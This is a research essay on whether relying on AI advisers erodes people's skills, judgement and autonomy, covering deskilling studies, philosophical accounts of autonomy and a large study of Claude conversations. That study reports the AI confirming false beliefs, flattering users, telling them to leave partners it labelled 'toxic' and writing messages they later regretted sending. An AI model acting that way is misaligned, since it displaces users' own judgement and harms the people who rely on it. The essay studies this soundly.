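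This study measured ability without the tool, but the drop may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the best results beforehand also declined the most, which would happen if those results had been partly luck.

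The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a loss of effort, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains that a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish this from a loss of skill.

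A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did worse in the final period than in the first, and three did better.

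The Norwegian trial is a better test of the premise, because a lost skill should still be missing after the AI is removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been a temporary effect that occurs while people switch between working with and without AI. Their own result is inconclusive, because it is also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, and the trial had no group that never used AI.

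Other colonoscopy studies also give little evidence of a lasting loss of skill. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after their hospital adopted it. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

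### Learners who got answers from AI

There is stronger evidence that people who rely on AI while learning acquire less skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), students at a high school practised mathematics with GPT-4 or without AI, then took an exam on their own. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

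In the study *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students practised with or without GPT-4 and then took an exam without it. According to an abstract of the study, those whose version worked like ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better in practice than students without GPT-4, but 17% worse in the exam. They also failed to notice that they had learned less. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided the harm. Because the students were still learning the material, the result shows that they acquired less skill, not that they lost skill they already had.

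Three randomised experiments from 2026 tested adults on skills they had learned at school. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans to solve fraction problems or answer questions about a text. About half could use GPT-5, which would give them the answer if asked. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 704 British adults, in which the AI gave a full solution only when explicitly asked. The table compares results on the final problems.

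| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, AI taken away | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI taken away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, fractions, first version | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Liu, fractions, second version | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Liu, reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |
| Maier and Schwabe, fractions | 65% | 62% | Not reported | Not reported |

The first version of Liu's experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the AI helped weak participants solve enough to stay in. In the second version they tested everyone's arithmetic beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

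People don't forget how to divide fractions in fifteen minutes. Part of the gap arose because the people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many of the others had been copying answers. Part of it also came from lower effort, since people who had used AI skipped more problems. If they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain about half the gap in each of Liu's experiments. Payment did not depend on right answers, so participants had little reason to keep trying when a problem was hard. Nobody tested them again the next day to see whether the gap lasted.

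Maier, Schwabe and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had used AI and people who had not, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap like the one in Liu's second version. The milder result is more likely due to how people used the AI. Fewer than 40% of participants in Maier and Schwabe's study ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of Liu's said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

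Both studies found that people who asked the AI for answers did worst afterwards. In Liu's second version, they solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group with no AI. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task. However, they had done about as well as everyone else on the test beforehand.

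Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of coding tools. It also describes one by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss of skill nor any learning after AI help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. However, slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

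In medicine, AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better without it than doctors who had learned conventionally, though the study included only six doctors.

### A month of judging the news

Deciding whether a news story is true is closer to personal judgement than working with fractions is, because it requires weighing evidence. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. They came back after two weeks and again after four. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

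Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items they judged afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than in the first session. Almost all of the drop came from fake stories, which they increasingly judged to be real.

This fall in unaided accuracy over a month looks like deskilling but may have other causes. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues think that people were tired or had become briefly dependent on the chatbot, and partly recovered between sessions. The study also had no group that judged news without AI for the month, so harder items later on could explain the fall. There is firmer evidence that people did not learn to spot fakes from the chatbot, even though it kept explaining them.

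### Effort and confidence

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. As *Brainrot* (2026) summarises, the more help people had, the weaker the connections between regions of their brains. This measures effort while writing, and we would expect people who let ChatGPT do the writing to make less effort than people who did it themselves.

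Only 18 of the participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their brains showed weaker connections than the brains of people who had written unaided before. But each group had only nine people, and the unaided writers had already practised the task three times. Weaker connections also do not necessarily mean worse essays.

Surveys have linked AI use to less critical thinking, but they rely on self-report. In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. The score came from a self-assessment scale, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who use AI at work how much critical thinking they did. Those who were more confident in the AI reported doing less, and many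 said their work had shifted from solving problems to checking the AI's answers, according to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026).

Neither survey followed people over time, so *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) is right that such results don't establish a decline in skill. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Lee's respondents may also have been sensible to think less about tasks that the AI does well.

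In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), some young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI said they believed their abilities were fading. One noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Others worried about critical thinking, and people who observed dependent users worried about those users' social skills. These reports could reflect a real loss of ability, or a loss of confidence in abilities that people still have.

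The best evidence about confidence comes from an experiment that took AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Two weeks after the block ended, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure.

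This suggests that AI use lowers people's confidence a little and that the effect is reversible. But the difference had not appeared by the end of the two weeks without AI, and about a third of the one-day group had dropped out by the follow-up, compared with a quarter of the others. Zhao and colleagues did not test anyone's abilities, so they can't show whether people felt more competent because they were more competent.

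Low confidence could still speed up a loss of skill. In Maier and Schwabe's experiment, people who doubted their arithmetic asked for complete answers much more often, and so got less practice. If relying on AI also makes people doubt themselves, reliance and doubt would each increase the other. But in the puzzle experiments on cognitive surrender, consulting an AI made people more confident even when it misled them, so some people lack the doubt that would warn them.

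### Whether this applies to personal judgement

Judging whether to forgive a brother is very different from adding fractions. Aristotle noted in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can be excellent at geometry but not wise about how to live, because that wisdom takes experience. People get that experience largely by making choices and living with the results. A man who lends his brother money and is never repaid learns something about his brother, and perhaps about how much he minds losing the money.

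People who follow a chatbot's advice still live with the results, but they may lose practice in judgement if they don't first predict those results themselves. Suppose a woman skips her sister's birthday party, expecting to be forgiven within a week, and her sister doesn't speak to her for a month. The woman learns that she misread her sister and can correct her view. If she had skipped the party only because a chatbot told her it would be fine, she would have no expectation of her own to correct, and would mainly learn that the chatbot was wrong.

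This argument applies much less to people who consult a chatbot than to people who defer to it. If the woman asks the chatbot what her sister might feel and then makes her own prediction, the result still tests her judgement. She also reads the moods of colleagues, neighbours and shop assistants all day without help. People are unlikely to lose a skill they use this often because they let a chatbot handle a few messages a week, although those may be the hardest messages, which would have taught them the most.

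The argument also assumes that people learn a lot when they decide alone. They probably do learn a lot from small choices, such as how to answer an offended colleague, because they make many of them and see the response quickly. But people get so little feedback on a decision about marriage that they can't lose much learning by following advice.

The main counter-argument is that good advisers teach. They can also pass on experience that no one person could gather, such as what tends to happen when couples reunite after an affair. People can learn from an AI that is much better than they are, as professional players of the board game Go have done. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the players' decisions did not improve after they watched the program AlphaGo beat a top player, but did improve once open-source programs let them see how an AI reasoned about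 its moves.

So an adviser could make its users better judges if it gives reasons, but not if it gives only verdicts. But Go professionals have a strong motive to learn from AI because they have to play their matches without it. A woman who can ask a chatbot about her sister whenever she likes has much less reason to remember its explanations. Rani's participants heard many explanations and still got no better at spotting fake news.

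Some evidence suggests that judgement is more at risk than simpler skills. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites an analysis of many studies in which AI greatly improved learning overall, but helped less with complex skills such as analysis and evaluation, or even harmed them. However, students practise these skills in courses where a teacher marks the result, so the finding may not apply to personal decisions about health, diet or relationships.

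### What nobody has measured

No study has yet measured whether people's judgement about their own lives improves or worsens over months or years of using an AI adviser. The longest experiments on personal advice have lasted weeks and measured other things. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering chatbot for three weeks. They became less satisfied with their real-world social contacts, and by the end were nearly as likely to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Their satisfaction may have fallen because they were getting worse at handling those relationships, or because they were comparing their friends with a more agreeable chatbot.

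Researchers could test at least part of personal judgement without knowing which decisions were right. They could ask people to predict, without AI, how a partner or friend would react to a piece of news, and then ask that person. They could also check whether people correctly predict how they will feel about a decision.

Researchers would have to vary who uses AI to find out whether it caused a change. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes giving teams at work an AI tool in random order and testing them without it at intervals. People who would take personal advice from a chatbot but have never tried it are getting harder to find, so blocking access, as Zhao and colleagues did, may be more practical. A block lasting several months could show whether adults' judgement recovers when they have to decide for themselves again. It would show much less about teenagers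 who had an AI adviser before their first relationship, because they may have no earlier skill to recover.

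## What deference does to autonomy

People might lose something by letting an AI adviser decide for them, even if relying on it did not weaken their judgement. The displacement argument depends on the premise that they do, even when the results are good. This premise is hardest to defend when the adviser is accurate, honest and serves only its user's interests, because mistakes or flattery cannot then explain the loss.

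People are usually said to lose autonomy by deferring to an adviser. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, so they also disagree about who loses it by deferring.

### The Whispering Earring

Scott Alexander (2012) imagined such an adviser in *The Whispering Earring*, a short story in a blog post titled *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. The earring first tells its wearer that she would be better off without it. If she keeps it on, it never repeats this warning, and whenever she has a decision to make, it tells her what would make her happiest. Its advice is always better than anything she would have thought of herself, though not always the best possible.

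The earring first advises on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfasts. Eventually it directs single muscles in a language of hisses and clicks, which the wearer obeys by reflex. None of the 274 wearers in the records regretted following its advice. Most became rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, had wasted away. A visiting sage talks to the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest part of the treasury.

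The discussion thread *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)* quotes Alexander's later comment that the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself" and not about technology. Readers still apply it to AI because the earring's advice isn't bad, so any objection to following it must rest on something else.

One early reader saw no other reason to refuse it. If somebody is living a happy and successful life, she asked, who cares who it is? Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat her brain, absorb her goals and then live a similar but better life. Someone who refuses the worm wants to live her own life, not just for a good life to be lived.

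*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* defends the earring by arguing that if a wearer keeps her goals, her tastes and her love for her family after her neocortex is gone, the earring must be storing them, so her mind may have moved into it rather than died. The essay treats the earring's first warning as a rough form of informed consent, and compares the earring to the stimulants its writer takes for attention deficit disorder, which help him do what he already wanted to do. It does not extend this defence to current chatbots, which are less competent than the earring and may not preserve their users' values.

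A person can be fully alive while somebody else makes her decisions, so the wearer could survive and still not govern her life. A critic in the essay's comments argued that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but "play less chess". Similarly, a woman who wants to choose her own husband can't get that from an adviser that chooses him for her, however happy the marriage. The essay's writer accepts that some people value the activity itself, but says he cares little about reasoning and struggling for their own sake. The two sides therefore disagree about whether autonomy is good for everyone or only for people who want it.

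Another of Alexander's readers complained that the wasted brain also makes the earring too easy to refuse. He imagined a pair of glasses that change how things seem to the wearer, with a knob to adjust the strength of the effect. Swindlers look like swindlers, people suggesting bad career moves have annoying voices, and salad tastes wonderful. The wearer makes every choice herself and feels in charge, so it is much harder to say what the glasses take away. A chatbot could influence its user in a similar way by describing one option more warmly than another.

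### Four accounts of autonomy

In his essay on enlightenment, where he complained about people who pay others to think for them, Kant called on people to use their own understanding without another's guidance. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, explains that there are two ways to fall short of this. Some people do not think about a matter at all and rely on somebody else's grasp of the reasons, like a toddler in a baby walker who is not really walking. Others can think perfectly well but let somebody steer them, like a child on reins. (Kant's own word for the goal is "maturity". In his moral philosophy, "autonomy" means something stricter, that the will gives itself the moral law.)

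Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) suggests a different account, in which autonomy depends on whether people approve of their own motives. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it would stop moving him to act, while the other is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the first does so against his own will.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. His example is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says when he hears the sirens. Odysseus temporarily gives up his freedom to act on the desire he approves of. Dworkin added that the reflection must be free of influences such as manipulation and hypnosis. On this account, a person can regularly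 follow someone else's instructions and remain autonomous.

Raz's *The Morality of Freedom*, which sets out the test for when to accept an authority, also describes an autonomous person as partly the author of their own life. For Raz, this requires the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To explain what an adequate range of options means, he imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with plenty of food and can decide only such things as when to eat and when to sleep. He also imagined a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so that all her decisions are about staying alive. Both make choices all day without having any real say over how their lives go.

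On relational accounts, people need others both to become autonomous and to stay autonomous. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several such accounts in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). A child learns to weigh reasons by arguing with parents and friends, and an adult whose family treats her opinions as worthless may stop forming any. In a 2014 essay, Mackenzie argued that autonomy includes the freedom and skills to make one's own decisions and answer for them, and also regarding oneself as entitled to do so.

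Andrea Westlund argued in a 2003 paper that deference can be compatible with autonomy, using the example of a wife who always puts her husband's wishes first. According to Westlund, the wife is autonomous if she is prepared to answer for living this way when challenged, and does not merely repeat her husband's view.

### Four people who defer

Four cases show how these accounts differ. In each, the advice is good.

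The first person has worn the earring for years. The second is a patient with type 2 diabetes who eats what her doctor tells her to without understanding why. The third is a man who asks an AI whether to leave his partner and leaves because it says he should. The fourth is a woman who is tired of planning meals. After thinking it over for a week, she decides to cook whatever an AI suggests and to make all her other decisions herself.

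| | Kant | Frankfurt and Dworkin | Raz | Relational accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earring wearer | Not autonomous | Not autonomous once she can no longer reflect | Not autonomous, because she has lost the abilities | Not autonomous, because she can't answer for her choices |
| Patient on a doctor's diet | Not autonomous about her diet | Autonomous if she approves of relying on the doctor | Autonomous | Autonomous if the doctor takes her views seriously |
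| Man who leaves his partner | Not autonomous | Depends on whether he approves of deciding this way | Probably autonomous over his life as a whole | Depends on whether he can answer for leaving |
| Woman who hands over her meals | Not autonomous about meals, but otherwise yes | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The accounts agree that the earring wearer is not autonomous only because her brain has wasted away. By the end the earring also controls the muscles she would use to express approval, so the fact that she never regrets anything doesn't show that she approves. A wearer in her first month is a harder case because she can still think and may be delighted with the arrangement. She could be fully autonomous on Dworkin's account, but on Kant's she has already stopped using her own understanding.

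Kant seems too harsh in treating it as a sign of immaturity to let a doctor judge one's diet. *Kant on Enlightenment* calls this too drastic, because it makes sense for people to divide such work among experts. The same chapter is more sympathetic to Kant's view that people should not let a pastor be their conscience. A patient relies on her doctor only for facts, unless the doctor also decides how much her health should matter to her.

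The disagreement is greatest over the man who leaves his partner. On Kant's account he has failed to think about one of the most important questions of his life. Kant also noticed that some people follow other people's rules partly so that they can blame someone else if things go wrong, as this man could blame the AI.

On an endorsement account, his approval of how he reached the decision bears on whether it was his, but his approval of the result does not. He might be very glad that he left and still wish he had worked it out for himself.

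Raz's conditions apply mainly to whole lives, so they do not settle whether a single decision was autonomous. The man could have stayed, left or gone to counselling, and nobody coerced or manipulated him. He remains partly the author of his life even if he took advice on trust for one decision. However, leaving a partner, like choosing one, may fall under Raz's exception for matters that are worth deciding for oneself.

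Westlund's account suggests a practical test. Suppose a friend asks the man why he left after nine years. He can answer for his decision if he can explain what was wrong with the relationship and why he could not accept it, but not if all he can say is that the AI advised it. But somebody who can give that explanation has probably come to understand the reasons and been persuaded by them, rather than deferring to the AI.

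The woman who hands over decisions about her meals does well on every account of autonomy except Kant's, and even Kant could grant that she used her own understanding to set up the arrangement. The arrangement covers one subject, she chose it for a reason, and she can end it next week. One of Alexander's readers proposed a similar rule for the earring. He would wear it for a day or two each week and take it off for a month if it ever told him to do something he could see no plausible reason for.

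### The argument that deference harms autonomy

The case for the Value premise can be set out in five steps.

1. Being autonomous means governing one's life by one's own values and reasoning.
2. When a person defers, an adviser's reasoning settles the question in place of their own.
3. So the person governs that part of their life less than they could have.
4. A person who defers on enough questions, or on the most important ones, governs their life as a whole less.
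5. Governing one's own life is valuable in itself, so this is a loss even if the adviser's answers are better.

The second step follows from the definition of deference, but the others are open to dispute. Frankfurt could reject the word "reasoning" in the first step, because on his account a person's approval matters more than who did the thinking. The third step is doubtful because delegating can be a way of governing. A prime minister who leaves the railways to a transport minister is still running the country. The writer who defended the earring would reject the fifth step. Amodei's worry about "puppeted" people who live well also depends on that step.

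Long before computers, people took advice on how to live from priests, parents and books. If they governed their own lives then, they should be able to do so with an AI adviser. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) similarly concludes that the considerations about autonomy seem to be the same for human and artificial advisers.

A practice can be old and still be harmful, and Kant was criticising reliance on these same advisers. A better reply is that people still had to use their own judgement when the older advisers were absent, ignorant or in disagreement. A village priest was not available at three in the morning and might know little about diet. Children left home, and two books on marriage could contradict each other. An AI will answer almost any question at any hour, so its users may need to choose to rely on their own judgement.

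The comparison sometimes favours the present, though. A villager who ignored the priest could lose the village's goodwill, whereas nobody punishes a man for ignoring a chatbot, so the man is freer by Raz's condition of independence. The objection therefore succeeds against the view that taking advice from an AI is bad in itself, but it does not show that somebody can defer about everything and still govern their own life.

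**Choosing an adviser is itself an autonomous choice.** Erler and Müller give the example of Theodore, who wants to invest his savings for retirement but does not want to learn how investing works. He leaves most of the decisions to a financial adviser he trusts and spends the time on things he finds more rewarding. It would be odd to criticise him for this. People do not care about making every decision themselves, and they can use their autonomy to decide which ones to make.

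Erler and Müller think this defence works less well for moral choices, because a person who always defers on weighty ethical questions, and can justify a choice only by repeating the device's advice, has failed to develop an important part of themselves. They also consider a bolder defence, based on the theory that a tool can become part of a person's mind. If Theodore always has a moral adviser on his phone and accepts its advice without hesitation, perhaps its reasoning counts as his own. But the theory is controversial, and it has the strange implication that the less Theodore questions the adviser, the stronger the case that it is part of his mind.

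Agreeing to use an AI adviser does not guarantee that the user's later decisions are her own. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for humanlike AI, argues that autonomy depends on who authors a decision, and that "surface consent" is no evidence of it. An AI can present one option as the caring one and gently repeat it until the user takes it for her own idea. Or she may use the AI for so long that she stops forming her own reasons and stops talking to people who might disagree.

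*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes an extreme form of this, called preference inversion, in which people come to experience their dependence as a preference. This is a theory about what could happen, not a finding, but it exposes a weakness in accounts of autonomy based on approval. If depending on an AI caused a person to approve of that dependence, their approval is poor evidence that the dependence is acceptable. Dworkin's ban on manipulation only partly solves this problem, because comfort and habit could produce the same approval without manipulation.

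Taken too far, this reply would discredit almost everything people care about. People also come to love a spouse, a religion or a home town through long habit, and nobody concludes that they don't really love them. A more reasonable test is whether they could still reconsider. Odysseus's sailors untie him once the ship has passed the sirens. The woman with the meal plan can cook for herself for a month and see whether she wants to go back, but a long-term earring wearer cannot reconsider in this way.

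**Good advice gives people more options.** Raz's account supports this objection. A man whose asthma is under control can take a job outdoors. A woman who learns that she would keep half the house after a divorce can consider leaving a husband she thought she couldn't afford to leave. If deferring to an AI about medicines or the law brings about such changes, it may add more to these people's autonomy than it takes away.

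This objection works for deference about facts. If the woman also lets the AI decide whether she should leave, she has gained an option but has not made the choice herself. The objection also depends on the AI being right about the facts, which this case assumes but real users cannot take for granted.

**People with no other adviser gain the most.** Untreated illness and fear can restrict a life much more than deference does, as Raz's example of the hunted woman shows. It would be callous to tell people who have no doctor, lawyer or friend to consult that they should go without advice to protect their autonomy.

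The fifth step still holds, because a loss can be well worth accepting. A patient who gives up some say over her diet and avoids a stroke is better off. However, relational accounts give a reason to worry about people in this position. If they talk to nobody but the AI, nobody asks them to explain their decisions, and they get less practice in answering for them. They gain most from the advice but also have the least protection if they come to depend on it.

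The part of the Value premise that survives is too narrow to support the displacement argument. Deferring about facts takes away little autonomy on any account except a very strict reading of Kant's, and on Raz's account it can add to autonomy. There is a much stronger case that people lose something when they let an adviser settle what matters to them, or when they can no longer take a decision back. Even then, people who put little value on deciding for themselves have a consistent reason to accept the loss.

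### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this in practice. It used AI classifiers to examine 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A quick screening removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as those about computer code, and left 110,233 for closer analysis.

Sharma and colleagues describe a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. They say explicitly that deference is not a problem in itself. Losing a skill is not a problem either, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count. This view is closest to an endorsement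 account of autonomy, with the added requirement that the person's beliefs be accurate.

A transcript rarely reveals somebody's deepest values, so the researchers measured the potential for each kind of harm. They compare this to the potential for harm in a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls which medicines a patient can get and how she understands her illness, and whether this disempowers her depends on how the doctor uses that power.

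The classifiers rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, Claude might fail to correct a wrong statistic in a mild case and confirm a delusion in a severe one. For value judgements, the scale ran from occasionally asking Claude's opinion to treating it as the authority on right and wrong. For actions, it ran from questions such as "should I send this now?" to handing over decisions in many areas of life. The table combines the rates in the paper with those in Anthropic's summary of it.

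| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day involving beliefs alone. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

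In the conversations about value judgements, Claude often labelled a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In the conversations about actions, it most often wrote complete messages for the user to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this and seldom objected. Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. If so, making Claude less sycophantic would solve only part of the problem.

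The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude had written or coached and regretted it straight away, with comments such as "it wasn't me". This is close to Frankfurt's idea of acting on a motive one does not accept as one's own. The researchers found no such evidence for value judgements.

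### The trend, and what users approved of

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose among conversations on the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase.

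The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to the models. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will give a thumbs down for one, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining ratings.

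Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. But when users seemed to have acted against their own values, they gave fewer approving ratings than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs still approved, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

Such ratings can affect training. Sharma and colleagues tested a grading model on 360 artificial conversations designed to get Claude to take over somebody's judgement. Picking the responses that the grading model scored highest barely changed the share that did so. Standard training of this kind may therefore do little to discourage the behaviour, even if it doesn't strongly encourage it.

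The approval has at least two possible explanations. People may enjoy these conversations in the moment but be worse off later, or, as the researchers acknowledge, they may want to defer. An endorsement account would count a settled wish to defer in favour of users' autonomy. But a thumbs up is a reaction to a conversation, and doesn't show that the user has reflected critically on whether to live this way, as Dworkin's account requires.

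The study also found that, in conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude, about a quarter of users seemed to have no working support from other people, because they had nobody, had fallen out with the people they knew or had rejected their help, though most users had some support. The potential for harm was also higher among users in distress. These are correlations, so they do not show that Claude made anyone more isolated or that these users would have been better off without it.

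### What conversation logs cannot show

The severe rates are so low that the classifier's mistakes could account for much of them, as a reader points out in the comments on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*. The classifier rated roughly 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screening, about 1%, as severe for beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of harmless conversations, it would produce nearly as many. The researchers compared it with human ratings of only 50 conversations, too few to rule this out. Its rating matched the human's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, so many conversations it wrongly called severe were probably moderate. The screening also missed about 12% of the moderate and severe cases.

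Even a perfect classifier could detect only part of a person's decision. A woman who types "tell me whether to leave him" may have been thinking about it for a year, and may want to see how she feels when she reads the answer. In the log, she looks the same as someone who has not thought about it at all. The log also doesn't show whether she decided beforehand to trust Claude on this subject and no other. Kant's, Dworkin's and Westlund's accounts all depend on facts of this kind.

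A user's comments about her own autonomy are less conclusive than they seem. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, distinguishes material autonomy, which is having real authority over a decision and the capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, which is feeling free. A user can feel free while an AI narrows her choices, or write "I can't think for myself" on a bad evening and decide well the next morning. Regret is also ambiguous, because people regret decisions that were entirely their own, and the researchers could detect it only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it.

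The method is also poorly suited to assessing the effects of good advice. The reader who raised the problem of false alarms asked how the study would score sound advice that gradually weakens someone's habit of deciding for themselves, and suggested that this might describe most conversations. The classifiers flag people who repeatedly hand over important decisions, whatever the quality of the advice. But they judge each conversation separately and mostly look for several such requests within one. Someone who asks Claude one question about her marriage in each of thirty conversations, and follows the advice every time, could be rated "none" or "mild" in all thirty.

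## The effects of many people sharing one adviser

If a woman who follows a chatbot's advice gradually stops judging for herself, her friends can still tell her when she is going wrong. The last premise of the displacement argument is that she will lose this protection because a few AI systems will advise nearly everyone.

If many people use the same AI advisers, their choices and opinions could become more alike. The companies that build the models could also gain influence over what their users believe and value, and people could start asking a chatbot what they used to ask one another. Each of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a company that told each user something different could influence them without making them more alike.

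### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose a million people want to know whether a popular supplement is safe, and the answer is the same for all of them. If they judge independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, about 200,000 people will be wrong, almost always within 2,000 of that number. If they all follow one adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, the average number wrong falls to 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that all million will be wrong and a 95% chance that none will.

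If every mistake does the same harm, the shared adviser is four times better, even though its mistakes come all at once. But some mistakes do more harm when everyone makes them, because hospitals can treat a few thousand poisoned people but not a million. The shared adviser is worse on average only if a mistake that everyone makes harms each person more than four times as much as an isolated one. Shared mistakes can also be easier to fix, because a company can correct one model much faster than anyone could correct 200,000 people one by one.

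Independent judges can also correct one another. Someone who asks seven of them and goes with the majority will be right about 97% of the time, more often than the adviser. If all seven repeat what the adviser told them, asking them is no better than asking the adviser once.

The example exaggerates how independent people are. They read the same newspapers and copy the same diets, so they made many of the same mistakes long before chatbots existed. It also assumes that everyone follows the adviser's advice. If only half did, about 400,000 people would still be right when the adviser was wrong.

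Personalised answers could make the adviser's mistakes more independent of one another. Suppose people ask whether the supplement is safe with their own medicines. The adviser may be wrong about different people for unrelated reasons, but one fault in the model may still affect everyone. The last row of the table is based on a 1% chance of such a fault and, if there is no fault, a separate chance of just over 4% that each person gets a wrong answer.

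| How a million people decide | Average number wrong | Usual result | Chance that everyone is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 200,000 | About 200,000 wrong | Practically none |
| One adviser, same answer for all | 50,000 | Nobody wrong | 5% |
| One adviser, unrelated mistakes | 50,000 | About 50,000 wrong | Practically none |
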